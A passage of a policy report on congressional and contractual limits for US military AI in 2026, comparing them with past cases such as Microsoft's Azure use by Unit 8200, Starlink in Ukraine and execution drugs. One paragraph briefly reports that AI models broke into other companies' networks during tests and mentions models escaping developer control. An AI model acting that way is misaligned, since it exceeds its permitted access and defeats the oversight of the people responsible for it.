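Several of the questions concern points that outsiders can only argue about at present:

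- Did the Pentagon offer other companies narrower language that it had not offered Anthropic?
- How does it decide what level of human judgment is "appropriate"?
- How does it check targeting information that AI has generated?
- Do the eight contracts allow surveillance that picks up Americans incidentally?
- How does it compare the accuracy of different companies' models for the same task?

In July Warren complained of the Pentagon's "continued refusal" to answer Congress or the public. No reply to her second letter is publicly known.

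A single senator cannot force a reply, but a committee can issue a subpoena and Congress can withhold money. Both usually need the support of the majority party, which in 2026 was the president's. Two sections of the Senate's draft defence bill would restrict travel money for the under secretary for research and engineering, Michael's post, according to the contents list in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). Congress often withholds such money until officials hand over something they owe it. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees both chambers' bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy.

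### Limits in the 2027 defence bill

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the yearly law that sets defence policy and authorises most military spending (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, so it is the most likely way for limits on military AI to become law.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June. The AI sections mostly follow a bill that two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, introduced two days earlier, and also borrow from Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. Liang reports that the committee's Republican majority accepted the text into the main bill, even though most of the separate proposals on military AI came from Democrats.

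The draft would make these changes, according to Liang and to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026):

- **Lethal force:** The military could not use AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment".
- **Control:** Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, step in, stop it and take manual control.
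- **Records:** Systems would have to keep the data and logic behind each choice of target. A central repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- **Surveillance:** The military could not use the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States.
- **Nuclear weapons:** AI could not make a decision to launch or detonate one.
- **Reviews:** The approval process in Directive 3000.09 would become law, with criteria for testing.

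The first rule uses the directive's undefined phrase, but the requirements on control and records give it some meaning. They still set no minimum time for a decision, so an officer who approved a target after a few seconds could comply as long as they could stop the weapon.

The records could be the most useful part, since an investigator could use them to check whether an officer approved each target, which a supplier cannot see. The committee would also leave the testing office responsible for checking that systems work against an adaptive enemy, which will be hard on a third of its budget.

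The Senate's surveillance ban would reach further than any company's contract. If the final text matches Bloomberg Tax's description, an analyst could not use any company's AI model to track everyone in a city through purchased phone records. OpenAI's clause covers US persons and nationals, while the Senate's ban would cover people in the United States. The ban would therefore protect a Spanish tourist in Chicago but not an American living in Madrid.

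Read literally, the ban would also stop the military from using AI to track a foreign spy in Chicago or a stranger circling one of its bases. Congress is unlikely to want that, so the ban's strength will probably depend on its exceptions. Liang notes that the committee's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills.

None of this bans autonomous weapons. The committee largely endorsed them and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them. Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) reports that the same draft orders the department to prepare to use AI agents "at scale and speed". According to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026), Kelly presented his provision as a way to keep human authority over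 lethal force as autonomous weapons spread.

### Competing bills and existing law

Other bills in Congress define autonomous weapons in different ways. As published by the U.S. Congress, the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act covers weapons that can "select and engage targets" without further action by an operator. Another bill, S. 4697, covers weapons that can "identify, select, or engage" targets on their own. Because S. 4697 uses "or" instead of "and", its definition could include an ordinary homing missile, which engages its target by itself after an officer has chosen it, unless another clause excludes such missiles.

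Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill on 2 June that would ban AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons as well as from the decision to launch them. The committee left that wider ban out of its draft.

The House draft emphasizes adoption more. The House Armed Services Committee lists sections on a framework for deploying AI models rapidly and on updating the policy for autonomous systems. Giovanni Rocco of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, writes that the House draft failed to strengthen human oversight of autonomous weapons (*Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*). The House draft does have a section on reporting AI incidents, so the two chambers may agree more easily on that part.

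Some rules are already in force. The defence act for 2026 includes a framework for assessing AI models, a steering committee on future AI and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons, according to the Institute for Law & AI. An earlier act requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days when it changes Directive 3000.09, so Congress may learn about Trump's rewrite of the directive before the public does. This requirement is much weaker than one to obtain Congress's consent.

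### Where the bill stood in December 2026

The Senate has not taken up its bill. A motion to do so on 14 July received 50 votes to 46 but needed 60 to pass, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Senate Democrats block NDAA amid concerns on Iran War, budget topline* (2026) reports that the Democrats who blocked it objected to the war in Iran and to the growth in defence spending. The war has therefore delayed limits on the AI that the military is using to fight it. Reed, whose AI text was in the bill, said Congress could revive the bill quickly if the parties settled the budget.

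The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Lee (2026) reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that House Republicans also arranged to attach it to a voting bill that had stalled in the Senate. Trump had said he would sign no other bill until Congress sent him that one.

In mid-October, Congress was still considering two texts, the House-passed bill and the Senate committee's draft. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares them. A week later, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, was still pressing for limits in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. News outlets had reported no agreed text or final vote by early December, so the Senate's limits did not yet bind anyone.

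### Purchasing rules and private safety deals

While Congress debates limits, the executive branch is writing purchasing rules that would remove them. The General Services Administration's March 2026 draft clause for civilian agencies would stop models from refusing work because of a supplier's own policies. It would also require suppliers to grant an irrevocable licence for any lawful government purpose, so a company that discovered a misuse could no longer stop it by withdrawing permission.

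This would extend the Pentagon's terms to agencies that have nothing to do with war. Anthropic's court victory in California protects its civilian government business from punishment, but the company could still lose much of that business by refusing the new clause. The clause would not force any company to sell, but a company that kept a limit would risk losing business with most of the federal government instead of with one customer.

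The Senate bill might also weaken suppliers' bargaining power. Section 1637 is about ensuring competition in AI purchasing, and section 1646 is about including alternative models on the Pentagon's generative AI platform. Competition should give military staff better and cheaper tools, but a limit on military use will survive that competition only if Congress imposes it on the Pentagon itself.

*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the White House was also working with AI companies on secret safety measures, while lawmakers criticised the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. The companies were proposing ideas partly to keep receiving federal contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' networks during tests.

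A private deal can take effect in weeks, and there are good reasons not to publish details of how a company contains a dangerous model. But Congress cannot enforce a measure it has not seen, and either side can drop the measure without the public noticing. The measures also seem aimed at models that escape their developers' control, which is a different problem from a military customer using an obedient model for mass surveillance.

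### How the public came to see contract text

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records and sue if an agency withholds them. An agency may withhold classified information and companies' confidential business information, but a judge can review whether it has withheld too much. The Intercept and a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology used the law to obtain the 400-odd pages on the four companies' deals.

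The government cited both exceptions, military secrecy and corporate confidentiality, when it blacked out descriptions of work that the Pentagon had added to the original agreements. It also withheld OpenAI's oversight section and the later text on "mission models", which would be the most informative parts about enforcement.

The lawsuit has produced more contract text than Warren's letters have, although the Constitution gives Congress far greater powers than a news outlet. But the lawsuit was slow, and the public didn't see OpenAI's February amendment until about seven months after the company signed it, long after the first and heaviest phase of bombing in Iran had ended. The government's confusion over the "minimal refusal rates" document also shows that someone can have an official copy of a contract and still not know which words are binding.

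The law is of little use for checking whether the Pentagon keeps to the contracts. Logs of what military staff typed would be classified for good reasons, and a judge is very unlikely to order their release. The public depends on inspectors general, congressional committees or cleared auditors to review them. Section 817 of the Senate bill, which covers reporting on "other transaction" agreements, might at least give Congress regular information about the type of deal the Pentagon used in July 2025.

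### Statute and contract compared

| | Contract | Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | The Pentagon, for one supplier's model | The whole military, for every model |
| Who can sue | The supplier | A person whom the breach has harmed, if they can prove it |
| Change of supplier | The limit ends with the contract | The limit stays |
| Waiver in wartime | Both parties can agree to one at any time | Only if the statute allows it, though presidents have ignored statutes |

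The Pentagon could not avoid a statute by moving to ChatGPT or Grok, as it could Anthropic's refusal. A statute would also change existing contracts without renegotiation, because an all-lawful-uses term does not permit a use that Congress has forbidden. Even a supplier that had asked for no limits could then object to that use as a breach. An engineer who reported it would be reporting a violation of law, which whistleblower protection covers much more clearly than a violation of company policy.

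The statute is hard to enforce through lawsuits. People under secret surveillance rarely know about it, whereas a company at least knows that it has a contract. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was certain to intercept their messages. Families of people killed abroad face even greater obstacles because judges generally decline to review targeting decisions. Congress could give someone the right to sue, or make funding depend on an annual certificate of compliance. Without such a provision, enforcement falls mainly to the internal offices that Hegseth has been shrinking.

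Legal limits can also fail in wartime. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some Americans' international communications without the court orders that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act required. His lawyers argued that his powers as commander in chief allowed it. The public learned of the programme four years later through a newspaper report.

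A president who secretly defies the law runs a greater risk than one who breaks a supplier's terms. Some officials will refuse to carry out an illegal order, and those who comply may be prosecuted under a later administration, whereas nobody goes to prison for breaching an AI company's usage policy. Congress can also make secret defiance less tempting by writing an emergency exception, such as one that lets the president suspend a rule for 30 days if he tells the intelligence and defence committees at once.

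### Speed and readiness

Opponents of legislation can point out that the leading model may change every month, while a defence bill takes most of a year. A rule written for today's models could forbid something that next year's models can do safely, and it would not bind China's military. The Senate's control requirements can also be difficult to meet in practice, because an operator cannot stop a drone whose radio link the enemy has jammed, and jamming is one of the main reasons to build a drone that can act alone. A strict reading of the requirements could keep such drones out of the fights where troops need them.

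Congress can address much of this by specifying what commanders must be able to do without prescribing the technology. A drone might satisfy such a rule if its commander set the area and time limit beforehand and it returned or shut down when it lost contact. Testing also helps readiness because it can reveal that a weapon would fail against a real enemy before troops depend on it. Congress passes a defence act every year, so it can correct a bad rule faster than it can correct most laws.

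The dispute with Anthropic also harmed readiness. The Pentagon spent six months of a war replacing a system its staff relied on, because it and Anthropic disagreed about limits that Congress had never settled. If a statute had already forbidden mass domestic surveillance, Anthropic would have had little reason to demand its own ban, and Hegseth could not have called the limit a company's veto.

The opponents have been right about speed so far. The Senate committee finished its draft more than three months into the war in Iran. Such delays are a serious drawback for rules on weapons, since new capabilities may keep arriving faster than Congress can write tests for them. They matter much less for surveillance, because a ban on tracking people in the United States prohibits a result, and Congress would not need to rewrite it each time a better model came out.

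## How suppliers of other technologies kept or lost control of use

Companies and scientists tried to control how governments used their work long before language models existed. Five attempts are documented well enough to compare with military AI: Microsoft's cloud services in Israel, Starlink's satellite internet in Ukraine, drugs for executions, exported arms and the atomic bomb. Each outcome depended on whether the supplier could see how its work was being used, whether it could stop that use, whether the customer had a substitute, and whether the law helped or hindered the supplier.

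### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's electronic intelligence unit, roughly the counterpart of the US National Security Agency. From 2022 it reportedly stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, so this is the closest known parallel to a military customer breaking an AI company's usage restrictions.

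Three news outlets made it public in August 2025. One of their reports, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, draws on 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and on internal documents leaked to The Guardian. The move to Azure let Unit 8200 keep the calls of millions of people, up from tens of thousands of suspects, and its staff described the goal as "a million calls an hour". By July 2025 Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equal to about 200 million hours of audio, though it is unclear how much of that belonged to Unit 8200. Three of the intelligence sources said officers had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources said the system had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

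Microsoft had already announced in May 2025 that an internal review and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms (Microsoft, 2025). The company acknowledged that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what the ministry does on other companies' clouds. But the phone recordings that the review missed were on Microsoft's own cloud.

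Nine days after the press reports, Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling. The reviewers now had a precise allegation to check, but they still did not open the data, because Microsoft promises customers not to look at their content. They worked from Microsoft's business records, such as financial statements and internal messages. These showed that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services, which supported parts of the press reports. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thanked The Guardian and told staff that its sources "had information we could not access". The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* points out that nobody examined the contents of the military data.

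Some people inside Microsoft may have known more. Its engineers were in daily contact with the unit, and one source said some of them had served in it. Another source told +972 Magazine that the unit was not supposed to tell Microsoft's Israeli executives exactly what it was storing, but that anyone could guess, since it had asked for space for huge numbers of audio files. Microsoft says it did not know about the surveillance. If the source is right, the knowledge never reached anyone who would act on it. OpenAI's plan to rely on cleared engineers could fail in the same way, because people who work beside a military unit every day may come to share its aims, or may feel that secrecy rules stop them from speaking to their employer.

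Microsoft seems to have seen a problem of this kind. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in early June 2026 according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026), Microsoft promises to look more closely at how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States. It also describes a new channel for staff to report misuse anonymously. The company did not explain what had gone wrong with the clearances.

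On 25 September 2025, seven weeks after the press reports, Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI subscriptions. It did not need a court order, and it kept selling the ministry other services. A company can therefore enforce a written term against a military at war if it runs the service itself and is willing to lose the business.

Microsoft's cut-off probably did not end the surveillance. According to Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*, the unit had stored up to 8,000 terabytes of data in the Netherlands and quickly moved it after the press reports, possibly to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the army commented. Moving that much data over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection takes about a week, so the unit had ample time while Microsoft investigated. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary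 Role* (Berger, 2025) recounts that Israeli military officials said the unit had backed up the data and lost no capability.

A later court filing suggests that some material did become inaccessible. *EVIDENCE AT RISK*, an article on the community news site The Yeshiva World, reports that Israel's security service told the FBI it had been unable to open the originals of certain recordings since September 2025. American prosecutors want to use copies of six of them against a man accused of taking part in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. No other outlet is known to have reported the filing. If the report is accurate, Microsoft's decision also affected a use few people would object to, because the company could not separate evidence in a criminal case from the rest of the archive without reading it.

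The law mostly left Microsoft free to decide. Israel's Justice Ministry had worried in 2022 that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains might lead to orders restricting cloud services, but Microsoft acted under its own terms. Berger argues that courts tend to defer to security agencies, which leaves technology companies as one of the few outside checks on surveillance. Berger also warns that agencies may respond by avoiding private suppliers, especially foreign ones.

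### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX, which now also supplies Grok to the Pentagon, had much finer control over Starlink than Microsoft had over Azure. It runs the satellites and the software, and every terminal on the ground needs SpaceX's permission to connect. SpaceX cannot read messages that users have encrypted, but it knows roughly where each terminal is, and in a war with a front line, a terminal's location reveals a good deal about how it is being used.

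SpaceX began supplying Ukraine with Starlink terminals after Russia's invasion in 2022, and Ukrainian troops soon depended on them. Elon Musk, who controls the company, reportedly restricted coverage twice in ways that affected military operations. According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography, cited by OODA Loop, Musk refused Ukraine's request to extend coverage to Russian-held Crimea. Isaacson first wrote that Musk had switched off existing coverage there, but later corrected this.

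In the other, more serious episode, three unnamed people told Reuters that Musk had told a senior engineer to cut Starlink coverage in areas including Kherson, a region Ukraine was trying to retake in autumn 2022 (Reuters, July 2025, carried in Deccan Herald as *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory*). The Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports* places the cut near the town of Beryslav, where Ukrainian troops were trying to encircle Russian forces. SpaceX called the Reuters report inaccurate.

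When a supplier refuses to extend coverage, a commander knows in advance what will not work, whereas a sudden cut can leave troops without communications in the middle of an attack. Starlink's owner had the power to make such a cut, and Michael wrongly attributed the same power to Anthropic.

In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had never intended Ukraine to use Starlink as a weapon and had taken steps to limit its use for controlling drones. Three years later SpaceX used similar controls to help Ukraine. Russian troops had obtained Starlink terminals, so SpaceX and Ukraine's defence ministry drew up a list of approved terminals and blocked the others near the front.

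Ukraine had no comparable service to switch to in 2022, so it could only bargain. That October, Musk indicated that SpaceX could not go on funding the service. The Pentagon responded by buying Starlink for Ukraine, which it confirmed on 1 June 2023. It withheld the contract's cost, length and terms for security reasons, according to Defense News' *Pentagon confirms SpaceX deal for Ukraine Starlink services* (2023).

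The US Space Force then bought Starshield, a military version of Starlink, under a contract worth up to $70 million. An Air Force spokesperson said the purchase covered terminals, network management and "end-to-end service", Verdict reported. In December 2024 another contract gave 2,500 more Ukrainian terminals access to Starshield's encrypted signal, which is harder to hack or jam, bringing the total to 3,000 (Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Gets US Contract to Expand Ukraine's Access to Starshield* (2024)).

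These contracts turned a favour into an obligation, but SpaceX still ran the network. The Pentagon therefore relied on the contract terms and on SpaceX's interest in keeping a large customer. Outsiders cannot tell whether the terms forbid SpaceX from restricting coverage. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, said in September 2023 that if the military was going to rely on commercial systems in war, it needed assurances that they would be available. Trump's order that no AI company be able to "prevent use of" a system that troops depend on reflects the same concern.

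### Drugs for executions

Most US states that execute prisoners use lethal injection, with drugs that hospitals use every day. The drugs' makers had a strong reason to object and little revenue to lose, because executions account for a tiny share of their sales.

The shortage began with Hospira, the only American maker of the anaesthetic sodium thiopental. It planned to produce the drug in Italy, where the authorities wanted a guarantee that none of it would be used in executions. Hospira concluded it could not promise this and stopped making the drug in January 2011. At the end of that year, the European Union put export controls on thiopental and similar drugs.

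States switched to another sedative, pentobarbital. In response, its Danish maker, Lundbeck, began sending all orders through a single specialty pharmacy in July 2011, which turned away prisons in states with the death penalty. Other buyers had to sign a statement that they would not resell the drug. Pfizer adopted similar limits for seven drugs in May 2016, by which time more than 20 American and European companies had restricted sales for executions.

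These contracts controlled the sale, but the makers could not see what happened to a vial afterwards. In Missouri, a distributor mistakenly sent the prison system a carton of the anaesthetic propofol, breaching its agreement with the German maker, Fresenius Kabi. The company could not simply take the drug back. But if Missouri had used it in an execution, the European Union might have restricted propofol exports, leaving American hospitals short. In October 2013 Missouri's governor postponed an execution and the state returned the carton. Fresenius got the drug back largely because that use could have put patients across the country at risk.

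Companies that sued to recover their drugs got mixed results:

- In Arkansas the distributor McKesson complained in 2017 that prison officials had obtained a paralysing drug through a doctor's licence, without disclosing its purpose, and had kept it after McKesson refunded the money. A judge blocked its use. The state's Supreme Court lifted the order on 20 April, and Arkansas carried out an execution that night.
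- In Nevada the drug maker Alvogen sued in July 2018, saying officials had bought its sedative by concealing what it was for. A judge barred the state from using the drug hours before a planned execution, which never took place.

A drug maker has to know that a prison holds its product before it can sue, and many states have made this harder to find out. A 2013 Georgia law makes the identity of those who supply its execution drugs a "confidential state secret". In its report *Behind the Curtain*, the Death Penalty Information Center, a research group critical of how states carry out executions, counted 13 states that passed new secrecy laws between 2011 and 2018. These laws hide distributors that have broken their contracts as well as pharmacies that fear protesters. States say that without the laws, suppliers would face harassment.

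Secrecy also helped states find substitutes. Texas, Missouri and Georgia turned to compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order and have no agreement with the large manufacturers. South Carolina carried out no executions for 13 years, mainly because it could not buy the drugs. It passed a secrecy law in May 2023, had pentobarbital by September and resumed executions a year later. Alabama instead switched methods and used nitrogen gas in January 2024.

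Executions in the United States fell from 46 in 2010 to 20 in 2016, but rose above 40 in 2025. Court rulings, politics and a long decline in new death sentences also affect these figures. South Carolina's experience is clearer evidence that the drug makers' refusal delayed executions by years, and that a state willing to hide its supplier could eventually get around it.

### Exported arms

When the US government supplies weapons to other countries, it attaches limits. The Arms Export Control Act allows foreign governments to use them for purposes such as legitimate self-defence and internal security, and buyers must agree not to pass them on without American consent. The Pentagon therefore enforces limits on use that go beyond a buyer's own law, although it will not accept such limits from its AI suppliers. Congress wrote the limits on arms, which is an important difference between the two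 cases.

The same law requires the government to monitor what happens after delivery. The Pentagon's programme, Golden Sentry, covers weapons sold between governments. For the most sensitive equipment, such as Stinger anti-aircraft missiles, inspectors compare serial numbers with their records and check that the equipment is stored securely, normally once a year. The State Department's programme, Blue Lantern, covers sales by private companies and mostly checks who the buyer is and whether the goods arrived.

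An inspector who counts missiles can discover that one is missing, but usually can't tell what the army fired the others at. In 2022, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found a similar gap in the monitoring of equipment in Central America. Guatemalan officials had misused Jeeps donated by the Pentagon, including near the offices of a United Nations-backed anti-corruption commission. The GAO told the Pentagon to assess whether its monitoring program, Golden Sentry, could give reasonable assurance that recipients used equipment only for its intended purpose.

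The GAO's report on Yemen the same year covered far more destructive equipment. The Pentagon administered at least $54.6 billion of military support to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates between 2015 and 2021, while their coalition's airstrikes killed many civilians. State Department officials could not show the GAO that they had investigated any incident for possible unauthorised use of American weapons. Journalists and the United Nations had documented many of the strikes. The main obstacle to investigating them was that American officials had political reasons not to look for a violation by an ally.

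Even counting equipment is difficult during a war. American inspectors could not visit the front in Ukraine, so the Pentagon relied partly on Ukrainian troops to scan and report equipment. In January 2024, its inspector general found that records were out of date for more than $1 billion of the $1.7 billion in equipment that needed the closest monitoring. The Pentagon could not confirm where all of it was, though that does not mean any had been stolen.

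Washington can stop future deliveries and sometimes does. President Ronald Reagan suspended sales of cluster munitions to Israel in 1982 after Israel used them in Lebanon, and the suspension lasted six years. President Joe Biden held back a shipment of 2,000-pound bombs for Israel in May 2024, but Trump released it in January 2025. Neither decision disabled weapons that Israel already had.

Complex weapons also need spare parts, so a supplier keeps some power over weapons it has already delivered. But cutting off parts is slow to take effect. Iran received 79 American F-14 fighters before its 1979 revolution, and the United States then cut off the parts. Iran kept some of the aircraft flying for decades by stripping others, making its own parts and smuggling in more.

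### The atomic bomb

The scientists who developed the atomic bomb during the Second World War had less control over its use than any of these suppliers. They worked for the US Army's Manhattan Project, which owned everything they made. James Franck, a German-born physicist at the project's Chicago laboratory, had foreseen this problem, and when he joined in 1942 he got a promise that he could present his views on the bomb's use to senior officials before it was ready.

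He used that promise in June 1945. The Franck Report, which he and six colleagues signed on 11 June, argued against a surprise nuclear attack on Japan. They reasoned that the United States could not keep its lead for long, because other countries knew the basic science and could build bombs within years. They believed that only an international agreement could then prevent an arms race, and that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed to reach one. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb on a desert or barren island, "before the eyes of representatives of all the United Nations".

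Franck took the report to Washington, where his superior, Arthur Compton, left it with an aide to the secretary of war. Historians doubt that the secretary read it. On 16 June four senior scientists who advised the government, including Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, reported that they could not propose a demonstration likely to end the war. They added that scientists had no special competence in political and military questions. OpenAI takes a similar position when it says that it should not oversee the government.

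The scientists in Chicago were also divided. In a July poll of 150 of them, 46% favoured a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender, while 26% wanted a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers. Another 15% favoured whatever use would be most effective militarily. Leo Szilard, who had signed the Franck Report, collected 70 signatures, including his own, on a petition to President Harry Truman. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, delayed the petition, and Truman never saw it. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki three days later.

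A mass resignation in Chicago would probably have changed nothing by then, because the laboratory there had finished most of its part of the work and the Army had the bomb material, designs and aircraft. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left on moral grounds in late 1944, but his departure did not slow the project. Secrecy kept the scientists from appealing to the public or to most of Congress, and nobody could object to a particular target before the attack.

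The atomic scientists had more success after the war, when they could speak openly. Many of them campaigned against a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role in running atomic research. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 instead put the programme under a civilian commission. The scientists had influenced who controlled the technology, but they gained no say over when to use the bomb, which was still the president's decision.

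### The five cases beside Claude Gov and OpenAI's cloud

| Case | Could the supplier see the use? | Could it cut the use off? | Did the customer have a substitute? | Did the law help the supplier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Only through business records; the press exposed it | Yes, seven weeks after the press reports | Yes, reportedly another cloud | It left Microsoft free to act |
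| Starlink in Ukraine | Terminal locations, but not encrypted content | Yes, area by area | No close one in 2022 | Little; the later contract terms are secret |
| Execution drugs | Orders only | New supply, yes; delivered drugs only through a court | Yes, after delays | EU export controls helped; state secrecy laws hindered |
| Exported arms | Mostly storage, seldom use | New deliveries and spare parts | Sometimes, at a high cost | Yes, but officials seldom enforced it |
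| Atomic bomb | Not before the attack | No | The Army already owned the bomb | No; secrecy silenced the scientists |
| Claude Gov | No | No, but Anthropic can withhold new versions | Yes, within about six months | It protected other business but let the Pentagon exclude Claude |
| OpenAI's cloud | Partly, by its own account | Yes, by its own account | Yes, rival models | Unclear, because key terms are unpublished |

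Claude Gov is most like the drugs, arms and bomb, because the supplier loses control once it delivers the product. OpenAI's arrangement is closer to Azure and Starlink, because the company says it still runs part of the service. Microsoft needed reporters to tell it where to look on its own servers. If OpenAI's classifiers work as described, OpenAI sees more than Microsoft did, because the classifiers examine the prompts themselves.

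Reporters would find it harder to uncover a breach on a classified American network, but they could still do it. Unit 8200 is also highly secretive, and several of its members talked to reporters. By then the archive had been growing for about three years, so leaks are a poor way to stop a breach early.

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon could turn to a rival. Drug makers came closest to solving this problem, because more than 20 of them adopted similar limits on the use of their drugs in executions. None of them wanted that business, and no state could punish them by shutting them out of the hospital market. AI companies, by contrast, want the Pentagon's business and have seen it punish a refusal.

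Microsoft also faced a weaker opponent than Anthropic did, because Israel's defence ministry could take its data elsewhere but could not exclude Microsoft from American government work. Microsoft is one of the eight companies with a classified-network agreement. Its action in Israel is therefore weak evidence that it would cut off the Pentagon.

AI differs from the other cases mainly in being general-purpose. A drug company can refuse to supply prisons and still supply hospitals, SpaceX can switch off service in one region, and Microsoft could find the relevant subscriptions partly because millions of recorded phone calls take up a lot of storage. A language model's uses are hard to distinguish by customer, location or storage. The same officer may use it for a travel form and a target list on the same day, from the same account and building, and a request for a program that matches phone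 records to names takes up less space than a second of recorded speech.

A copied model such as Claude Gov also doesn't run out or get worse with use. Drugs expire, armies use up their missiles and jets need parts, so the suppliers of these products regain some influence over time. A copied model loses value only as newer models surpass it, though that happens much faster than a fighter jet becomes obsolete.

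Each new version of an AI model gives its supplier another chance to bargain, as each new order did for the drug makers. But rivals release new versions just as often, and the Pentagon can switch to a rival's model more easily than Iran could find parts for its F-14s.

An AI model can also be trained to refuse certain uses, and those refusals can remain in place after delivery. Propofol and the atomic bomb had no such built-in limit. The drug works the same way in a prison as in a hospital, and nothing in the bomb restricted which targets it could be used against.
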